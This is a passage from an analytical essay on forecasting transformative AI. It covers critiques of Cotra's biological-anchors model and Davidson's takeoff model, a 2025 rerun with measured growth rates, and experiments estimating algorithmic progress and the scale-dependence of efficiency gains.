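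The count of operations might also be too low. Cotra counted the computation in nervous systems, but a simulation of evolution would also need to include the animals' environment. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* raises the possibility that this environment is at least as complex as the brains inside it. Cotra acknowledged that simulating the environment would take far more computation than storing text or simulating an Atari game.

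*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects instead that the evolution anchor's total includes too much. More than 90% of it comes from nematodes, whose individual computations have no obvious bearing on how humans evolved. Astral Codex Ten had argued that such flaws barely matter because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving a plausible one near the middle. The essay replies that if a procedure produces absurd extremes, there is reason to doubt the middle too. The nematode objection is stronger against a central estimate than against a bound. Including nematodes only loosens an upper bound, but Cotra also gave the evolution anchor 10% of the weight in her distribution, so its relevance affects her forecast.

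In Cotra's model, cheaper hardware alone would also not make the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP affordable. AlphaStar's cost implies about 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2019. Cotra caps the improvement in price at a factor of a million, which gives 10^23 FLOP per dollar. Even a trillion-dollar training run would then buy only 10^35 physical FLOP, six orders of magnitude too few. The model can reach the anchor only by also counting algorithmic progress, so even this bound depends on the growth of knowledge, which Yudkowsky says nobody can graph.

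Commenters also disagreed about how much one can infer about nearer possibilities from such a distant bound. One proposed spreading probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between a level of compute known to be too low and one known to be enough. GPT-3 used about 10^23 FLOP, so a bound of 10^43 leaves 20 orders of magnitude with 5% each and puts the median at 10^33. If evolution had needed 10^63 operations, each order would get 2.5% and the median would be 10^43. His opponent answered that programmers often cut a method's compute use tenfold by refining it, but reductions of twenty orders of magnitude come from switching to a different kind of method, whose compute needs may be unrelated to the original's. The bound does change the forecast under the even spread, but the size of the change comes from the choice of that spread.

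### What argument can settle without data

The 20-watt argument shows that matching a brain's use of some resource isn't, by itself, a reason to expect brain-like ability. The argument from bounds shows that a method can be useless for picking the most likely year and still limit how late the date could reasonably be. One commenter doubted that the two sides disagree about whether biological anchors make a strong case for a median near 2050. They may disagree only about how useful the bounds are. Neither argument can provide a value for *R* or show that the brute-force route works.

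Evidence from other technologies could help with the comparison between brains and machines. According to a document written in support of the comparison, the performance gap between natural things and their artificial counterparts is, at any given time, roughly constant across fields. One reader called this a crazy argument, but said what would make him believe it: fixed rules for choosing the measures, more examples, and the same analysis repeated for years such as 1950 and 2000. He also wanted a theory of why the gap should be constant, and a reason to compare the sizes of a brain and a network instead of the computation that went into training each.

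Another commenter asked why the comparisons left out how much cargo a bird and an aeroplane can carry, or how many digits a person and a computer can multiply in ten seconds. If the gap between biological and artificial systems varied by many orders of magnitude from one field to another, the brain would be a poor guide to the compute that AI needs. A stable gap would give Cotra's defenders the empirical link between the two that Yudkowsky says is missing.

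## Whether the models return the assumptions put into them

Compute-centric models turn a handful of uncertain inputs into a probability of transformative AI for each year. Some critics think the calculation adds little, so a median of 2050 mostly restates what the modeller already believed. Every model's output depends on its assumptions, so this criticism matters only if a few inputs largely determine the date and the modeller had weak evidence for them. Analysts have tested it by changing the inputs to see how far the date moves, and by comparing the inputs with what happened after 2020.

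### How the spread and the trend fix the date

Take the even spread from the previous section, which gives each of 20 orders of magnitude a 5% chance of containing the compute requirement. If effective compute starts at the bottom of that range and grows by *g* orders of magnitude a year, then

Chance of arrival in a given year = 0.05 × *g*

and the median date comes after 10 / *g* years. At 3.6-fold annual growth, *g* is 0.556, so the chance is 2.8% a year and the median is 18 years away. Brains and evolution affect this result only by setting the two ends of the range.

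Cotra's distribution is very wide, though not flat. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that it gives non-negligible probability to requirements from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who, according to Astral Codex Ten, is married to Cotra and helped with her report, described the model in much the same way while defending it. He said that a broad range of horizon lengths covers roughly the whole space between a human lifetime and evolution, so it is easy to end up with about 5% probability per order of magnitude of compute, or a couple of percent a year.

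So the two sides largely agree on how the model works. Christiano sees no fault in it, because if forecasters know only that the requirement lies somewhere in a huge range, they should conclude that the probability accumulates slowly. The model would count against anyone confident that AI is centuries away, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* credits Cotra with rebutting such forecasts. But its author had thought before 2020 that AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and still thought so after reading the report. The model does little to narrow that range for a reader who already holds it.

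Christiano also thought the most plausible criticisms came from looking at current AI systems and judging directly that they are close to having transformative effects, or that they probably aren't. Either judgement would concentrate the probability in a much narrower range than the anchors do.

### Moore's law

Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's forecast depends on Moore's law, because if computers keep getting cheaper for long enough, a developer can eventually afford almost any amount of computation, even enough to rerun evolution. He supported this by reducing the hardware improvement in her model. The probability of transformative AI by 2100 was 78% with her full hardware forecast, 52% with an improvement of about 860-fold, and 34% with no improvement.

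Another critic repeated these figures but took the rise from 34% to 52% to be the effect of a mere sixfold improvement, and concluded that the model produced nonsense. Christiano pointed out that the rise covers about three orders of magnitude, and the critic later corrected the error. By Christiano's count, the rise from 52% to 78% covers about four more. Each order therefore adds six or seven percentage points, as one would expect from a requirement spread over some 20 orders. (His total of seven is one more than Cotra's cap on price improvements, so the later orders may be worth slightly more.)

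These numbers support part of nostalgebraist's claim. In Cotra's model, transformative AI is likely this century with cheaper hardware and unlikely without it. But the probability without it is still 34%, so the forecast doesn't depend on Moore's law alone. Cheaper hardware also matters much less to the forecast for the next ten or twenty years, as Christiano pointed out.

There are specific reasons to doubt that hardware will keep improving for decades, so Astral Codex Ten is too generous in treating continued progress as an ordinary background assumption, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first. One reader of Cotra's report, who works in a field close to chip manufacturing, pointed out that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. A leading factory that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion, and world output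 that year was about $85 trillion. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost the world's entire annual output by about 2080. Another reader replied that each new factory also produces far more, which has kept the cost per chip fairly steady. They agreed that progress would slow if manufacturers had to settle for smaller factories, but disagreed about how much.

Nostalgebraist also remarked briefly that the 34% depends on Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress, which she had barely researched, and this point turned out to matter more than his main argument.

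### Fixed numbers in place of ranges

Cotra spent most of her effort on the compute requirement and gave it a full probability distribution, but she entered spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress as single best guesses. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* makes this its main objection. Cotra did vary these inputs in her conservative and aggressive scenarios, but her headline curve uses only the best guesses, so it understates her uncertainty about the date.

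Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the same criticism. Astral Codex Ten quotes him as judging the model overconfident because it uses fixed values for the halving time of compute prices and for algorithmic efficiency, rather than distributions that change over time. He also correctly guessed that algorithmic progress would be faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data.

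To show how much this matters, the table repeats the worked example from the first section with other growth rates and gives the year in which effective compute reaches each requirement.

| Annual growth in effective compute | Requirement 10^28 | Requirement 10^35 | Requirement 10^41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.46-fold (Cotra's three trends at face value) | 2033 | 2051 | 2066 |
| 3.6-fold | 2029 | 2042 | 2052 |
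| 10.7-fold | 2025 | 2032 | 2037 |

If the requirement stays at 10^35, changing the growth rate moves the date by 19 years. In the top row, lowering the requirement from 10^35 to 10^28 moves it by 18 years. A modeller who treats growth as known therefore leaves out an uncertainty as large as the one the anchors represent.

The commenter expected a corrected forecast to be wider and later. Cotra had assumed that compute prices would halve every 2.5 years, although they had recently been halving every three to four. She gave some weight to the faster long-term trend and to a powerful new chip one of her advisers had mentioned. The commenter found these reasons weak and thought there was an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic. He suggested similar caution about anything that might depend on hardware, including algorithmic progress. A reader replied that extra uncertainty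 makes early dates more likely as well as late ones, so the objection should raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030. The commenter was right that the forecast left out uncertainty, but its largest error turned out to be one that made its dates too late.

### The 2025 rerun

In 2025 an analyst whom Astral Codex Ten identifies as John Crox made two changes to Davidson's model, using growth rates that Epoch AI had measured. The model forecasts full economic automation, or AI that could do any task people were paid to do in 2020, after up to a year of engineering work to integrate it.

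Crox first raised the assumed growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year. He then lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP. For the lower figure, he judged that the systems of late 2024 had used about 10^27 effective FLOP and could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He extrapolated from there using Davidson's estimate that going from AI that can automate 1% of tasks to AI that can automate all of them takes about six orders of magnitude of effective compute.

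| Settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original values | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox also expected growth to slow as training runs became harder to finance. With this in mind, he built three scenarios, in which full automation arrives in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035, and gave an overall mean of 2030.

The measured growth rates alone bring the model's AGI date only to late 2034. Reaching 2030 also depends on the lower requirement, which Crox called the more debatable of his two updates. He admitted that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data and thought anything from 1% to 10% was possible. Astral Codex Ten gives a simpler account, in which putting Epoch AI's numbers into the model yields AGI in 2030.

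The two accounts also give different growth rates. Astral Codex Ten reports that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. Crox's post gives a measured rate of about 12-fold, mainly because its figure for physical compute is higher. Crox multiplied growth of at least fourfold in physical compute by threefold algorithmic progress, while Astral Codex Ten multiplied 3.6 by 3.0 for the same two factors to get 10.7, with rounding. The gap makes little difference in the worked example, where the lines cross after 11 years at the higher rate and 12 at the lower.

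The gap between 2.5 and 3.6 for the original assumption is larger and harder to explain. Crox's figure of 2.5 matches the settings in Davidson's interactive model. The settings for world output, the share spent on chips and the share of chips used for training multiply to about 1.9-fold annual growth in physical compute. The software settings multiply that by about 1.24, which gives about 2.35, and slow gains in hardware efficiency plausibly account for the rest. The 3.6 in the other account is also Astral Codex Ten's figure for measured growth in physical compute alone, so it may be a mix-up.

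The share of the forecasting error that comes from algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Astral Codex Ten says Cotra and Davidson assumed algorithmic improvement of 30% a year when the true figure was 200%. With Astral Codex Ten's totals, that error accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall in predicted growth, measured in orders of magnitude. With Crox's figures, it accounts for only about half, and underestimated growth in physical compute accounts for the rest. The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the task and the methods compared, which is a question for retraining experiments.

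### An odd result in Davidson's model

Better measurements can't correct an assumption built into a model's equations. One such assumption in Davidson's model affects when AI starts to attract very large investments.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson introduces the effective FLOP gap, the ratio of the training compute needed for AGI to the training compute needed for AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022. His best guess is 10,000. The model derives the requirements for every other level of automation from this gap and the requirement for AGI. It also assumes that investment accelerates once AI can automate 6% of tasks.

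One critic made the hardest tasks harder by raising the AGI requirement from 10^36 to 10^39. He also raised the gap between the AGI and 20% automation requirements from 10^4 to 10^7, so the requirement for 20% automation stayed at 10^32. This should have changed nothing about the easy tasks, but the model then reached 6% automation about two and a half years earlier.

The critic traced this to the code. If *G* is the gap and *R*₂₀ the requirement for 20% automation, the code sets the requirement for 5% automation at

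*R*₅ = *R*₂₀ / *G*^(2.5/7)

Raising *G* from 10^4 to 10^7 lowers *R*₅ from about 10^30.6 to 10^29.5. A wider gap at the top of the scale therefore reduces the requirement for automating tasks at the bottom by a factor of about twelve. The effect disappeared when the critic rewrote the code to set the early requirements as fixed fractions of *R*₂₀.

In a second test, the critic supposed that some trick would turn AI capable of 20% automation into AGI with almost no extra compute. This brought AGI forward by a little over a year in the original model and by 3.4 years in the edited version. He acknowledged an argument for the formula, which is that if tasks beyond the 20% level are close together in difficulty, the easier ones may be too. Davidson seems to have chosen the formula partly for convenience, and wrote that he expected a different shape at the low end.

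A shift of two or three years is small beside the decade that Crox's changes produced. The critic's more general point is that a sensitivity analysis which changes one input at a time shows how the model behaves, and a modeller needs a separate argument that the world behaves the same way. Davidson had found that, for a fixed AGI requirement, a wider gap leads to earlier AGI, and he offered this as a lesson about the world. His equations give that result when only the gap changes. But whatever widens the gap in reality might also make AI costlier to adopt or human labour harder to replace. When the critic changed several inputs together in this way, the model produced later AGI.

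### One bad parameter or a bad method

Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra built a sound model but got one important number, the rate of algorithmic progress, badly wrong. Progress since 2020 has come largely from compute, and her assumptions about spending and hardware prices were close. Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought her forecast near to current ones. The worked example supports this, since replacing her rate with a threefold annual gain, while leaving spending and prices unchanged, moves the crossing from 2051 to 2036.

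One problem with this verdict is that Crox's date of 2030 also depended on lowering the requirement by almost four orders of magnitude. Davidson's original value was in line with Cotra's biological anchors, whereas Crox based his on what existing AI systems could do. His update therefore preserved the framework more than the biological basis for the requirement.

The retrospective scores the forecast against newer forecasts, since AGI hasn't arrived. It says the corrected date "matches the current vibes". The match shows that the model can reproduce what informed people now believe, but many of them have seen the same Epoch AI data, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

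The essay that sides with Yudkowsky rejects the verdict altogether, because its author thinks Cotra's inputs had no connection to the thing she was estimating. As an example of a legitimate rough estimate, he estimated the number of car dealerships in the United States. He guessed that 300 million people each buy a car every five years, that each purchase takes two hours of a salesperson's time, and that a dealership has ten salespeople who each spend 2,000 hours a year on sales. This gives 6,000 dealerships, but the actual number he found was 60,000. He could then look for his mistakes, and concluded that dealerships probably have only three to five salespeople and that buying a car takes longer than he had assumed. Nobody can check an estimate of the compute required for transformative AI in this way until someone has built it.

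He also distinguishes two reasons for averaging estimates. A charity evaluator might estimate the value of malaria nets by two methods that should agree, then average the results to reduce noise. Cotra instead averaged over rival hypotheses about what determines the compute requirement, which helps only if at least one of them is close to the truth. He takes the dominance of nematodes in her evolution anchor as a sign that none of her hypotheses is close.

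Astral Codex Ten reports that removing every anchor except the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes Cotra's result. The forecast therefore depends little on the other anchors, including the one that relies on estimates about nematodes, but the remaining anchor could still be wrong. Averaging the anchors also protects against error less than their number suggests, because the genome anchor and the three neural network anchors, which together carry 75% of the weight, are all calculated by multiplying by the same estimate of how much computation the model performs per subjective second. If that estimate is a thousand times too high, all four requirements are at least a thousand times too high, and averaging them can't cancel the error.

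The essay's objection is much stronger against the requirement than against the growth rates. Cotra could have studied the records of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress further, and later researchers did measure these trends, but there is only indirect evidence for the requirement. Astral Codex Ten argues that the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out, because AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds and haven't transformed the economy. However, Cotra's horizon length is a property of training, and it needn't match the length of task that a finished system can complete.

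### Whether the inputs were adjusted to fit

A commenter on the retrospective suggested, in a version of Yudkowsky's charge of tuning, that social pressure had more or less settled Cotra's conclusion in advance. On this view, if she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have changed something else to keep the date respectable. The commenter pointed out that Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Opinion in the field was moving the same way, and she attributed the revision more to further thought and conversation than to events.

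The blog's author replied that he had considered this and come to believe it less, because Cotra had little choice about the input that went wrong. Hernandez and Brown's paper was essentially the only study she could use. She knew of an older one, which mostly predated modern machine learning, and set it aside. He added that the forecast would have been far too late even if she had rounded their figure the other way.

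Cotra's cautious adjustment delays the date in the worked example by about seven years. Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months implies a 1.68-fold gain each year. With that value unadjusted, effective compute grows about 3.1-fold a year and reaches 10^35 in 2044 instead of 2051. The evidence available at the time caused a larger error. But the commenter could reasonably reply that Cotra's 2022 revision listed about five changes, none of them simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so she could have reached an earlier date in other ways.

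This suspicion is hard to test because it concerns what a forecaster would have done if an input had been different. Forecasters rarely publish the values they tried and rejected. A later revision doesn't settle the matter either, since new evidence changes the views of both the forecaster and the rest of the field. Critics can also raise the suspicion against any date, and have accused forecasters both of placing AGI too far off for anyone to check and of bringing it forward so that they will live to see it.

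Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short timelines, recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each parameter to the value he thought correct, and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked why, if the same model could give 2030 or 2050, he didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuitions. He agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, and said he uses models partly to refine his intuitions. Two forecasters can use a spreadsheet this way to find which input they disagree about, but the date it produces is not independent evidence for either of their views. To get independent evidence, someone would have to set the inputs before anyone had seen the resulting date.

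## Experiments on whether compute requirements survive a change of method

Cotra assumes that better methods steadily lower the compute requirement. Researchers can test this on past progress by training models with older and newer methods and measuring how much compute each method needs to reach the same performance. An estimate made for one method helps predict the next method's requirement only if the ratio between the two requirements is roughly predictable.

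### Yudkowsky's backtest

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky worked out what Cotra's halving time of two to three years for compute requirements would imply about past AI systems. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, is a transformer, a network design from 2017. Two years of progress should halve the compute needed about once, so researchers should be able to match GPT-2 using only pre-2017 techniques and about twice the compute. By the same reasoning, 2006 methods should play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players a decade later. They should also match any 2021 result with only about fifty times as much compute.

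Yudkowsky thought these predictions were plainly wrong. In 2006, researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep, and making them wider helped little. In 2007, a winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models because nobody had a standard way to turn that much compute into one better model. If a method stops improving as compute grows, no multiple of its compute will let it match a later method.

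Cotra had partly allowed for this in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, where she distinguishes steady progress from breakthroughs that make a previously impossible training task feasible. A defender could class the rise of deep learning after 2006 as a breakthrough and decline to extrapolate the halving time back that far. That defence applies to the Go prediction but not to the GPT-2 prediction, because deep learning was already well established when the transformer arrived.

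### Running new methods at an old level

Cotra relied on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), in which Hernandez and Brown trained newer image classifiers only up to the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 design. They found that a 2019 design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach that level. Yudkowsky asked a slightly different question, which was how much compute an old design would need to match a newer one's performance. The ratio between the two designs' compute requirements would be the same in both cases only if the newer design's advantage were the same at every level of performance, and Hernandez and Brown's experiment couldn't test that.

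They also cited a 2013 study by Katja Grace that covered chess, Go and several kinds of mathematical software. Algorithmic gains in these fields were roughly 50% to 100% as large as the gains from hardware, and they mostly came in small steps. Grace considered her figures optimistic, since people tend to measure the problems on which progress is fast. Her study supports the view that progress in Go was smooth, but it predates AlphaGo, so it doesn't cover the change of method that Yudkowsky had in mind.

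For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published systems instead of retraining them. They estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. People usually quote this result as a threefold improvement each year, although 22,000-fold over eleven years is closer to 2.5-fold a year.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of such a large gain. They took a small transformer and swapped its components one at a time for older versions, including the optimiser, the activation function and the way the network encodes word order. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared a modern transformer with all the tested improvements to an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the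 usual design for language before the transformer. The transformer reduced compute by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Adding estimates from other papers for better data, better ways of splitting up text and mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of the network at a time, brought the total to about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

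### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to about 29 million parameters for the transformer. They fitted each family's error with the formula

Error = 1.9 + *A* × *C*^(−α)

where *C* is training compute and 1.9 is the error that no amount of training removes. The exponent α describes how quickly extra compute helps. They found α = 0.093 and *A* = 86.2 for the modern transformer, and α = 0.067 and *A* = 39.7 for the LSTM.

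If two methods have the same exponent, one needs a fixed multiple of the other's compute at every scale. With different exponents, the multiple changes. Setting the two errors equal gives the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with *C* FLOP, and dividing by *C* gives the transformer's advantage:

Gain = (39.7 / 86.2)^(1/0.067) × *C*^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 9.4 × 10^−6 × *C*^0.388

The table compares this with an imaginary improvement that saves a factor of six at every scale.

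| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Constant improvement | Transformer over LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6 | 6 |
| 10^17 | 6 | 37 |
| 10^19 | 6 | 220 |
| 10^21 | 6 | 1,300 |
| 10^23 | 6 | 7,900 |

An experimenter at 10^15 FLOP couldn't tell the two improvements apart. From there, each hundredfold increase in compute makes the transformer's advantage six times larger, even with no new inventions. A researcher who compares frontier models with an LSTM baseline over several years will record this growing advantage as rapid algorithmic progress.

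Gundlach and colleagues reverted the transformer's post-2017 components and found a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to the modern 0.093. This suggests that the later refinements reduced compute requirements by a nearly constant factor across scales. At 2023 scale, they reconstruct a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352. A 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data (the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling) contributes another factor of 3.7. The gain from this correction also varies with scale, though they calculated it from published formulas without retraining any models.

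These results conflict with a steady halving of compute requirements. At 2017 compute levels, the transformer's estimated advantage is about 77-fold, while Cotra's rate implies only about a twofold gain over the two years before GPT-2. Even a halving every eight months, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, implies only an eightfold gain. Nobody in the study trained an LSTM to GPT-2's level, but the gap is large enough that Yudkowsky was probably right about this half of his challenge.

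An LSTM would still have needed only a finite amount of compute to match a 2023 system. A forecaster who knew that amount in 2016 would have overestimated the compute needed by a factor of a few hundred, because the transformer needed less. At 3.6-fold annual growth, the predicted date would have been four to five years too late. The forecast would still have been meaningful, even though the transformer is the change of method that people in this field most often call a paradigm shift.

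Much of this depends on extrapolation. The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, but the total is for models that used about 10^22. If the true gap between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller than the measured one, and the curves still meet the data at 10^16 FLOP, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper gave about twice the revised total. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs. Dropping one setting that the older literature recommended reduced the LSTM's error from 6.5 to 5.9.

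### What happens to effective compute

If algorithmic gains grow with scale, the algorithmic multiplier in effective compute depends on how much physical compute the developer has. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with figures from the earlier version of the paper. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithmic efficiency improved 21,400-fold for a developer whose compute grew with the frontier, doubling about every 7 months. For a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it improved only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that gain came from the transformer.

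Forecasts that treat spending, chip prices and algorithms as separate trends therefore attribute some growth to the wrong trend. If spending on compute stalled, measured algorithmic progress would slow too, because part of it consists of old inventions becoming more useful at larger scales. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual estimate of algorithmic progress to economists' estimates of productivity, which measure the growth that known inputs don't explain. In an appendix, the paper considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise capabilities only while there is enough training compute to use them. There it also treats the bias towards large scales as conclusively established, which is hard to justify while the main retraining evidence comes from very small models.

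The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The developer's efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at a constant factor of two relative to an ordinary transformer, which means no progress. The example assumes that mixture-of-experts saves the same factor at every scale, which may be wrong. Forethought cites one estimate of a sevenfold saving at 10^22 FLOP and another of a twentyfold saving at 10^20, and in both cases the saving is still growing.

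Other improvements may shrink with scale. Discarding low-quality text helps a small model, but Forethought cites a paper claiming that the benefit falls as compute grows, until it is best to discard nothing. So a small retraining experiment can overstate the gain for frontier models as well as understate it.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The most recent retraining experiment, Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), separated the effects of data and model design. It took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. Patel and Han trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data accounted for a factor of 12.0 over the period, and better recipes for a factor of 3.7.

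Patel and Han concluded that the two kinds of gain were mostly independent, because the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. But their estimate of the combined gain is 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate factors gives 44-fold. The improvements saved much less together than their separate values suggested, as in the component experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. Patel and Han also argue that efficiency is the wrong measure for much model research, because its main benefit was to stop very large training runs from breaking down.

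Researchers who compare existing systems usually report faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability scale and relates capability to training compute and release date. On this scale, multiplying compute by *e* (about 2.7) adds 0.168 units, while a year of better methods adds 0.297 at the same compute. A year of better methods therefore raises capability as much as multiplying compute by *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

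Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) measured how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls, which is known as catch-up. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, his median estimate was a 16-fold reduction a year and his overall guess was 20-fold.

| Estimate | Evidence | Annual gain |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small language models, retrained | 1.6 |
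| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, retrained | 1.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small language models, retrained and extrapolated | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Statistical fit to past language models | 3 (1.5–64) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical fit to benchmark results | 6 (2–50) |
| Scher | Catch-up between released models | 20 (2–200) |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, since some are statistical intervals and the one for the benchmark study covers different families of models. Still, all three retraining estimates are lower than all three estimates from released systems. One reason is that the retrained models are too small to benefit fully from methods that work best in large ones. Another is that comparisons of released systems include everything developers changed, such as better data, some of the training after pretraining, and practice on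 benchmark-style questions.

Some of the apparent gain comes from not counting all the compute used. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities while using about 3% of its training compute. The usual figures exclude the compute used to train the larger model, so they show a saving of more than thirtyfold. This saving is real for a developer who already has the larger model, but it doesn't show how much compute it takes to reach a capability for the first time, which a forecast of transformative AI needs.

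Catch-up estimates also rest on very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold efficiency gain in a month, or about 240 million-fold (5^12) in a year. Epoch AI cites this as an example of how the method can fail. Statistical fits avoid such extremes by assuming that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could lower the growth rate in Ho's 2024 study by up to a factor of nine.

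Astral Codex Ten reports that measured progress also depends on the task, differing by an order of magnitude between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and hard ones. It classes AlexNet-level image recognition as easy, which would help explain why Cotra's main source gave such a low rate.

Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, though it calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs don't look that different. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), attributes most of the gain to data. Methods that help more at larger scales could also account for much of it. But capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute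 grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by old methods working better at larger scales.

### Whether reasoning models are a paradigm shift

Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, are trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, so they use far more test-time compute than their predecessors. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, denies that they are the kind of shift Yudkowsky predicted. He counts two breaks in the trends so far. Training runs started to grow faster around 2010, which Cotra already knew about, and the length of tasks that AI can complete started to grow faster around 2024. He thinks the 2024 break was probably too small to matter much over the twelve orders of magnitude of compute between GPT-3 and Cotra's typical requirement.

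One of his critics answered that Yudkowsky had been talking about exactly this. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times as much as GPT-4. The critic's supporting figures are about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for GPT-5, a 2.5-fold increase. GPT-4.5, released between them, used more than 10^26, so training compute fell from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. These figures are approximate and come from a chatbot's summary of Epoch AI's estimates.

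The smaller increase in compute didn't bring a smaller increase in performance. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), GPT-4 and GPT-5 both greatly outperformed their direct predecessors on benchmarks. GPT-5 disappointed some people mainly because developers had released so many models between the two.

Ordinary algorithmic progress explains part of GPT-5's improvement. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it grew about 14-fold in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Combined with 2.5 times the physical compute, that raised effective compute about 36-fold, well short of the hundredfold that earlier generations got from physical compute alone. A tenfold annual gain would raise effective compute about 650-fold, enough to account for the whole improvement. But the tenfold estimate already includes gains from reasoning training, so it isn't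 evidence that reasoning training was unimportant.

In a more direct estimate, Ho and Berg (2025) found that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute. If progress is equivalent to tripling compute each year, that is about two years of progress at once. Gundlach and colleagues point out that each use of these models also costs substantially more.

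A commenter who defended Cotra accepted that test-time compute had produced about two years of progress almost for free, but doubted that this could continue. He argued that test-time compute soon costs more than hiring a person, and that reinforcement learning is between a thousand and a million times less efficient than pretraining. He also thought the gains from reinforcement learning were narrower than they looked, and had come quickly only because developers started from almost nothing. His efficiency range is too wide to predict when the gains would stop.

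Some developers had similar concerns. In early 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and others said they could keep expanding reinforcement learning at the current rate for only one or two more years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) likewise expected that progress might slow once this kind of training used most of the available compute. Both concerns are about how long the rapid expansion can last, and a method that reaches that limit can still have permanently lowered the compute requirement. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) reports that some models now keep improving when given far more test-time compute than they ever used on a task in training. That weakens the claim that the gains from test-time compute run out early, though users still have to pay for that compute.

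Reasoning models also depend on earlier growth in compute. Reinforcement learning works by rewarding successes, so the model must already succeed some of the time. Millidge makes this point in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, and Epoch AI thinks the same training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. If so, a forecaster could treat reasoning training as another method whose value grows with scale, which fits Alexander's view better than his critic's. Forethought thinks this dependence on scale is likely but sees no conclusive evidence for it.

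### How to recognise a shift

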